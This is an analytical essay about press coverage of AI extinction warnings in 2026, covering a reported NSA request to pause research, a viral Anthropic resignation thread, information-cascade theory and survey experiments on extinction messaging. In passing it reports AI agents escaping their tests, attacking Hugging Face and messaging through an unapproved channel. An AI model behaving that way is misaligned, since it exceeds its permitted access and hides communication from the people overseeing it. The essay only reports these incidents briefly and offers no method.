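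Axios supported the Times report on 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was "unclear if all did". VandeHei added that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent than the other two. The article named no source for the request. If VandeHei and the Times reporters talked to the same officials, the Axios story provided little independent support for the Times report.

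On 8 December the agency finally responded. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described it as pushing back on the reports. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. These accounts are compatible, because an agency can truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI after asking two companies to stop one line of work. It therefore seems more likely than not that the agency made the request, but nobody has confirmed this on the record, and it remains unclear whether the companies complied.

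An earlier leak had better evidence behind it. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, the reporters had seen Chen's internal message, which warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI declined to comment. The leaker may have had an agenda, but that would not change what Chen wrote. The message does not show that the government was behind the order.

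### Stories that needed anonymity

If editors refused all anonymous sources, readers would mostly learn about unreleased models from the companies that make them. These disclosures can be valuable, as Anthropic's prospectus was, but the companies decide their timing and wording. OpenAI would probably not have volunteered the terms it had been imposing on departing employees. The public would not have known about the reported pause, because the companies left it out of their statement and the agency avoided the question.

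Anonymous sources can also calm people down. In the first days of December, neither the government nor the companies would say which cryptography had the newly found weaknesses. Johnson described the dire speculation that followed, including fears that banks could become vulnerable within days or weeks. Some of the most useful reassurance came from two unnamed people who told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking. A newsroom with a strict ban on anonymous sources could not have printed what they said.

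Reporters could make such stories easier to judge without identifying their sources. Axios could have said roughly how many of its sources had worked with the unreleased models and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. If that might identify someone, an editor could still separate claims about the models from claims about how staff feel. After the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that Americans deserved to "hear directly from these employees", Raw Story reported. A congressional committee could question them, in closed session if necessary, and could also ask for the test results.

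## How a resignation post became world news

Jacob Coxon signed his warning, unlike the unnamed employees in Axios' coverage. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Five days later the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the episode.

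### The thread and the replies

After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Much of the thread was about why they carried on anyway. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He did not think a private company should make that decision, and wrote that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

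Stanciuc (2026) pointed out the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake. Coxon's complaint was that it could not withstand the pressure to compete. He also had few secrets to reveal. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before he owned any of its shares. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would have to later. This is much milder than "neither company is acting responsibly", and it probably reached far fewer people.

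Coxon had already given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview when he posted the thread. By paddo's account, the Journal published its story 18 minutes before his first post.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, the estimate that made him famous, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported, and that he worried about AI building smarter versions of itself, which was happening faster than expected. Anthropic's official rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations was also "low", which the company had raised from "very low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks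 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also weighed in, writing that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Marks said the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic told CBS only that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

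Television coverage followed within a day. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) interviewed the Journal's reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, on 9 September. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* recounts with some amusement that Coxon talked to Axios, Time and Wired, and that somebody created a Wikipedia article about him. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon compared AI development to the film *Terminator*. By the end of the week, the story had run in India and Slovenia, and a former British minister had cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a treaty.

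On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He shared Coxon's view of the danger but agreed less about the remedy. In an essay published the day before, he had called for a slower pace and ruled out a halt to training.

### The qualifications that dropped out

Hubinger's remark about present models was one of the first details that news coverage dropped. Axios quoted him at length on the morning of 9 September but left the remark out. CBS News also omitted it from its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, which is all that many people would have seen. Some much smaller outlets included it, among them Gaydio and the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, although Monitor's article, *Anthropicov raziskovalec vidi 10-odstotno možnost, da nas bo umetna inteligenca pogubila*,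 changed "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent.

The coverage also confused two time frames. Coxon's "end of the decade" is around 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" lasts until 2036. Axios opened its story by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", and paddo's summary also applies "this decade" to Hubinger's estimate. The shorter period makes his estimate much more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, which Hubinger did not claim, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean only about a 4 percent chance over the first four.

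Reporters also lost track of who had estimated what. Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about his estimate of the chance. On the News Hour, Ramkumar paraphrased him as saying "we think" the chance was more than 10 percent, and the host then seemed to credit the figure to Coxon. Marks had opened his post by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic, but Axios left this out when it quoted him. The most extreme case was an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, whose headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented a worried employee's forecast as a threat by the company. Newport does not believe in the danger himself, and in a later essay he called superintelligence a fairy tale.

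The message is still worrying with its qualifications restored. A senior safety researcher thought there was more than a one-in-ten chance that AI would kill everyone, and he knew of no adequate plan to prevent it. But a reader of the full posts would have worried about future models rather than the one on their phone, and would have known that the probability was one man's estimate.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, but most people heard that estimate as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane would crash. Many found the literal claim so hard to believe that they concluded Hubinger had either blundered or was marketing Anthropic's share sale, though Geoffrey Hinton and others had been giving similar numbers for years.

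### What a view counts

X counts a view each time a logged-in user sees a post, whether or not they read it. Someone who sees the same post on a phone and later on a laptop can count twice. Coxon's 169 million views therefore came from a smaller, unknown number of people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, first gives the figure correctly as views but later refers to "over 100 million accounts". But the count also leaves out everyone who came across the story only on television or in a screenshot.

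View counts are still useful for comparing posts on the same site. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post therefore had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, or nearly 28 times as many by paddo's later count.

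The three messages differed more than the comparison suggests. Leike criticized one company's priorities, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, a phrase Semafor quoted in its headline, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). But he was writing about "a whole series of interconnected crises", and Gizmodo noted that in a footnote he referred readers to a book on CosmoErotic Humanism. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everybody soon, a claim anyone could understand and repeat.

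Most of the views came early. The News Hour reported 70 million on 9 September, Axios reported more than 115 million the same day, and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million on the 10th. So about two-thirds of the views that paddo counted on the 13th had arrived within roughly a day. Coxon's CBS interview and Amodei's agreement on CNN came too late to explain those early views.

By 13 September people had reposted Coxon's message 164,000 times, or about once for every 1,030 views. Sharma's got about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views, so Coxon's viewers were about five times less likely to pass the message on. Repost rates normally fall when a post spreads beyond the people who already care about its subject, but the low rate means that a typical view of Coxon's thread represents very little interest in it.

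### Why this post and not the others

When Wired asked Coxon why his warning had attracted so much attention, he called it "a question of timing" and pointed to the recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their tests. Nathan Lambert gives a similar explanation in Interconnects. He writes that people had been raising the alarm for years with little effect, until the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs made the public more receptive. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had already turned against data centres.

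One problem with this explanation is that the public had nearly as much reason to be alarmed in late July, when AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" soon after the break-in. The letter's signatories far outnumbered Coxon and his colleagues, and some were very senior, but it attracted far less attention. It did not mention extinction, though, so perhaps the public was ready to be alarmed and the letter did not trigger that alarm.

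Ramkumar thought it mattered most that Coxon was quitting the industry and no longer had "skin in the game". This may have made Coxon more believable, but Sharma had quit as well.

The reaction of Coxon's colleagues is a more promising explanation. Paddo argues that a resignation is one person's claim, but becomes a disclosure when the head of alignment research endorses it and gives a number. The newsletter The Rundown AI also credits Hubinger's reply for the spread. Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which many people privately hold a view but keep quiet for fear of standing alone, until a few speak up and make it safe for the rest. This fits Coxon's account of executives who expressed fear only in private.

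Paddo overstates the contrast when he writes that earlier resignations met with silence from the companies. In May 2024 Sam Altman publicly replied to Leike that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. But Hubinger went further than Altman by conceding that the work might fail and everyone might die. It is unclear how widely Coxon's post had spread when Hubinger answered it. Well-known people tend to respond to posts that are already spreading, so his reply may have been partly a result of the post's success.

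Sceptics focused on coordination. They noted that the Journal's story and the thread appeared 18 minutes apart, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert accepts that there was some planning, but calls it "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told safety advocates in group chats beforehand and asked them to amplify the posts, but cites no messages. He also mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who predicts catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day, which could have been planned or a coincidence.

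People who want attention for an announcement commonly give one newspaper the story first, and they usually get an ordinary amount of it. Coordination can explain how the thread found its first readers, but not why it did so much better than the many other announcements planned the same way. Lambert himself thinks nobody involved expected the result.

Some of the difference may have been luck. In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They put some participants into eight separate groups, where each person could see how often earlier members of the same group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but for the rest almost any result was possible. X shows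 its users similar running totals, and nobody can repeat the events of September to see whether Coxon's post would spread as widely again. With one case and at least four explanations, there is no way to say how much each contributed. The colleagues' replies seem the best supported explanation, because they were new, they came early, and they changed what reporters could truthfully write.

### Two kinds of cascade

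Lichtenberg also uses two theories of how beliefs spread. In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "availability cascade" for the process by which a belief gains plausibility because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each repetition makes a danger seem more probable and gives more people a reason to mention it. Kuran and Sunstein added that some people repeat a belief they privately doubt because they don't want to look ignorant or heartless. They also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists who understand the process and try to start it.

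Someone who saw Hubinger's 10 percent estimate in six places that week would probably have felt they had seen several estimates, though it was the same one each time. Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the information cascade in 1992. In their model, everyone remembers accurately and reasons correctly from what they can see. Suppose that several editors decide, one after another, whether a warning is sound, and that it is initially as likely to be sound as unsound. Each editor has a private source who is right two times in three. Editors can see what earlier editors decided, but not what those editors' sources told them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an editor tosses a coin.

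The first editor can only follow the source. If the second editor's source agrees with the first editor's decision, the second makes the same decision. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second editor tosses the coin. That gives three possible results:

| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
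| One right, one wrong | 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 | 2/9 |

If the first two editors agree, the third should copy them even when their own source says the opposite, because two matching decisions outweigh one tip. The fourth editor knows that the third would have copied either way, so learns nothing from that decision and copies too. Every later editor does the same, whatever their own source says. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third editor is in the same position as the first.

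Whether a cascade starts after the first two editors or after a later pair, it is therefore 2.5 times as likely to be right as wrong. In the long run, 5/7 of cascades (about 71 percent) are right and about 29 percent are wrong. A hundred editors in agreement would then be only slightly more reliable than one editor judging alone, who would be right 67 percent of the time. If 25 of them had compared what their sources said and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 96 percent of the time.

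The theory describes some of the people in the Coxon story much better than others. Hubinger and Marks had their own knowledge and had held their views for some time, so they were not copying anyone, and their replies were new evidence, at least about what Anthropic's staff believed. Most of the people who liked the post had no private information to ignore. The closest match is an editor who doubted that the resignation was important but ran the story after seeing it lead every rival's site. Even that editor might have thought that readers wanted the story, which would be a commercial judgement rather than a mistaken inference.

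In both theories, the belief that spreads can be true. If the September coverage was a cascade, that would explain why so many people heard the warning, but it would not show whether AI will kill people.

Information cascades are also fragile because they rest on the evidence of only one or two people. A small amount of good public information can overturn one, and a single editor who checks a claim can supply it. That week, a quotation was circulating in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the thread "outlandish". Paddo looked for the original, could not find it and left the quotation out. Nobody can yet check whether AI will kill everyone by 2036, so a mistaken cascade about extinction, in either direction, could last much longer.

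### The Erdős problems and Moltbook

Two earlier episodes show how quickly a claim can be corrected when the evidence exists. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. Other OpenAI staff had made similar posts, and admirers shared the claim as proof that AI could now do original mathematics.

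Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site labels a problem "open" if he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. This literature search was useful, since some of the papers were obscure, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself. Weil deleted the post. The correction took only days because Bloom, who kept the list, was on X and anyone could read the papers.

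People who concluded from this that AI could not solve open problems were also soon proved wrong. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Erdős had posed in 1946, The Decoder reported, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Lambert lists another OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, among the events that made the public take AI seriously.

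The second episode was an alarm rather than a boast. Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents were supposed to post while humans only watched, opened at the end of January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion, complaining about their owners and proposing a language that humans could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently. Takeoff is the point at which AI starts to improve itself rapidly. The site claimed to have about 1.5 million agents.

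Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and the site had no way to check that an agent was an AI, so a human could post as one. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced some of the most widely shared screenshots about secret communication to people promoting their own messaging products, and found that one showed a post that did not exist. The institute has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone, so it had no obvious reason to play the story down.

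Moltbook was poor evidence that agents were conspiring, but the worry was not foolish. Less than six months later, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages through an unapproved channel.

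## What experiments show about the effect of extinction stories

Jacob Coxon's warning got 169 million views, but a view count doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. A poll alone can't establish that either. If people who have read about AI extinction worry about it more than others, the stories may have worried them, or they may have read the stories because they were already worried. An experiment rules out the second explanation because the researcher decides who reads what.

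### How an experiment isolates a cause

Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to read an extinction story or to join a control group that reads nothing or something neutral. With enough volunteers, the groups will be nearly the same on average in age, politics and earlier worries, and in traits nobody measured. If the people who read the extinction story end up more worried than the control group, the story is very probably the reason. Some researchers instead question the same people before and after they read something, with no control group. This gives much weaker evidence, because people asked the same question before and after an alarming article can guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

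Even a well-designed experiment can mislead if it tests enough hypotheses. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Someone who tested 69 false hypotheses could expect three or four to look true. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study, which means recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They can also correct their results for the number of tests.

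### Extinction headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. It describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered 69 hypotheses. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

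One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

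Participants then rated statements about catastrophe, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or "be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up likelihood and seriousness. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they used all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column corrects for the number of tests, and results below 0.05 pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

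| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
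| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The effect was modest, but participants read only five headlines.

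Only one of the seven results for present harms suggests that extinction stories distract people from those harms. In the second experiment, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the significance threshold after correction. The third experiment did not replicate this result. Its published figures imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely. In the first experiment, concern about present harms rose along with fear of catastrophe, perhaps because people who learn another reason to distrust AI trust it less in general.

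In the third experiment, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but rated the two about equally on impact. That is surprising if they were picturing human extinction. They may have put anything serious near the top of the scale, so their impact ratings are a poor guide to how much they would give up to prevent either one.

Ratings are also limited as a test of distraction because the hypothesis is about scarce attention, and a reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten. An editor, however, has only one lead story, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for funding, regulators' attention and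 institutions' agendas. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The finding prompted people on the other side of the argument to restate their views. Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter for its speculative dangers, welcomed the article and wrote that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the institutional version of the hypothesis had not held up. In his view, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction were reluctant to cooperate but had often benefited from each other's work, for instance on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This is a judgement about American policy and not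 experimental evidence, but Narayanan is well informed and had little reason to flatter his former opponents.

### Longer articles about benefits and risks

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary news reading, published in Science Communication in 2025. They wrote two mock news articles of a little over 400 words each and showed them to Americans in May 2024. One article said AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but warned of errors, surveillance and students who would never learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The analysis included about 3,000 people from a panel that matched the census on age, sex, race, education and region.

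The negative article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the positive one raised it by only 0.24. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, whereas the positive article had no clear effect on it. Trust in science generally fell among readers of the negative article.

Some of the difference between the control group and the groups that read an article may not come from the articles. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. This may be why the control group had 1,330 people and the others had 829 and 877. The groups that read an article therefore probably contained more patient people.

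A bigger limitation is that the negative article was about everyday dangers rather than extinction. The experiment shows only that a few minutes of bad news about AI can lower support for developing it. An earlier experiment by James Bingaman, Paul Brewer and colleagues, published in 2021, included a one-sentence warning that AI could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". Of the participants who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no message and 59 percent of those who read an optimistic one. Palm and colleagues suspected that one sentence was too little to change people's views. People may also find a warning about the end of humanity less convincing than one about a wrong diagnosis.

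### Smaller tests of extinction messages

Some tests have used real extinction stories, but with fewer people and weaker designs. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to inform the public about such risks, ran ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about AI, and then made the list again. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, between 26 and 64 percent of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, depending on which item they saw. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

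The study had no control group. Someone who has just watched a CNN report in which Stephen Hawking warns that AI could end the human race will probably write "AI" when asked to list things that could end the human race, whether or not the report was convincing. The researchers also counted a participant who moved AI up the list as a success but treated one who moved it down as unchanged, so awareness would have appeared to rise even if people had shuffled their answers at random.

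In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more news items on 350 Americans and suggested that items from trusted outlets had a greater effect. An article in The Economist raised awareness in 52 percent of its readers, compared with about 30 percent for two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. But the items also differed in content, and effects varied even within Time. An article there by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, demanding that AI development be shut down, raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 percentage points, while one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4.

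AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a slightly better test with much weaker results. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. One argument was a decoy about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. About 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. The decoy was poor at raising estimates but not the worst, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

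These results suggest that much of the change in people's answers in such surveys is noise. AI Impacts also found that people changed their answers more often with a slider than with a text box, presumably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. In an early round of the test that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Forty participants are too few to prove much, but many news stories about extinction also quote a sceptic, so an experiment that shows people only the warning may exaggerate the effect of a balanced story.

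*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after about an hour of argument and discussion at the Harvard talk in March 2026. The audience was already far more worried than AI researchers are, and the respondents' average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may be easier to persuade or may feel more pressure to agree with the speaker, but without a control group there is no way to tell which. The speaker, Nate Soares, was one of the study's two authors.

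### Who gives the warning, and in what words

The argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' test, although news stories about extinction rely heavily on it. A commenter suggested that many participants might have found it reassuring, because it cited experts who gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5 percent, while half of the participants had started at 11 percent or more. If so, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent would also have been nothing new to many of them. But people who answer 11 percent in a survey may not mean it literally, and hearing a similar number from someone who builds AI could still shock them.

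Warnings from company leaders also failed to persuade conservatives in focus groups held in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how participants turned a dial to show their reaction to messages about AI risk. In late July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing. In August the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, and catastrophe began to seem plausible to both groups. Most participants had not heard of the incident, though it had made national news weeks earlier, and many were horrified.

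Engagious credited the incident, but it had also changed other parts of the script. The August version, for example, acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the complaint that AI was making people dumber with one that AI was dehumanising them. The two rounds also took place weeks apart, and participants were not randomly assigned to a script. Still, the result makes sense, because a listener who distrusts Altman has to take his word for a warning but can judge a break-in by what happened. In July, participants had already backed six proposed interventions whether or not they worried about future disasters, so supporting specific rules did not require fear of catastrophe.

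One careful experiment tested whether the messenger matters, though with news about AI's effect on the environment rather than extinction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's rating of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it was attributed to the scientist and 30 when it was attributed to the outlet. The messenger made almost no difference to other outcomes either. But both messengers were neutral professionals. People might find a researcher who gives up a job to deliver a warning more convincing, and a chief executive with shares to sell less convincing.

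Critics of AI coverage also complain about language that makes AI sound human, such as headlines that call a model "rogue". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language between January and May 2026 on 815 Americans who had passed a reading test. They edited explanatory articles so that one version said nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and another said nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no substantial difference to whom readers blamed for harms or whether they thought humans could lose control. Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can support the absence of an effect, which is more informative than failing to find one.

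A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The packet changed their views substantially, so the method could detect a shift when there was one. People responded much more to what the articles claimed than to how human the machines sounded. This is mildly reassuring about words like "rogue", though Hou and colleagues tested wording in calm explainers and didn't try the word in a frightening news story.

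### Whether extinction is a poor message

Some people who take extinction risk seriously think campaigners should mostly talk about something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of their argument. It points out that people tend to avoid reminders of their own death, and often respond to them by defending beliefs they already hold. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people remember and care about information that connects to their own lives, and nobody has experienced losing control of a superintelligence, whereas most parents can imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot.

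All three tendencies come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that these explain reactions to AI. One obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which millions of Americans watched even though it was about death on a huge scale. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was part of human experience in a way that an AI takeover is not. This distinction is fair, but it suggests that the problem is unfamiliarity more than death.

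In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Each person did this 15 times, so each message was shown about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

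This method ranks the messages reliably but provides little evidence of whether they would move people to act. One theme has to come last, even if every message would have prompted action or none would have. Nobody was given a petition to sign, and people are poor judges of what would make them act. In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning message might therefore lead more people to retrain than to write to Congress.

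Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Better-written messages might have improved the result for extinction too, although a message's theme mattered more than its style in the study.

Trippenbach and colleagues also noted that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement and that internet searches for "AI extinction" had remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide. They suggested that much of the public might be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the idea of extinction.

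Ten months later, Coxon's post made that suggestion look wrong. It named no victim and did not soften the message, and people still talked about it for weeks. But viewing a post on X takes far less effort than calling a senator, so the attention doesn't show that the post mobilised people. The break-in at Hugging Face had also just provided the kind of concrete event that Trippenbach and colleagues said was missing. Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, and those worries may have made them more receptive to a warning about extinction. The response in September 2026 is therefore strong evidence against the claim that people can't engage with extinction, but only weak evidence against the claim that jobs and children are better subjects for a campaign. Nobody knows how people would have responded to an equally famous post about children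 that week.

### One reading and months of coverage

Nearly all these studies measured people's views within minutes of reading. No experiment seems to have checked whether an extinction story still affects its readers a month later. Studies of political persuasion suggest that much of the effect would fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British adults who discussed political issues with a chatbot, is one of the few with a follow-up. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the chatbot's effect had shrunk to about 14 percent of its original size when researchers contacted participants again. A conversation demands more thought than a headline, so the effect of headlines might fade even faster.

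Repetition could make up for some of this. Suppose that each story has the same immediate effect and that a share *r* of it survives until the next story. A steady stream of stories would then settle at

1 / (1 − r)

times the effect of one. If 40 percent of the effect survives a month, one story a month would add up to about 1.7 times the effect of a single story. With one story a week, *r* would be about 0.81 and the total about five times as large. But the tenth story probably moves a reader less than the first did, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

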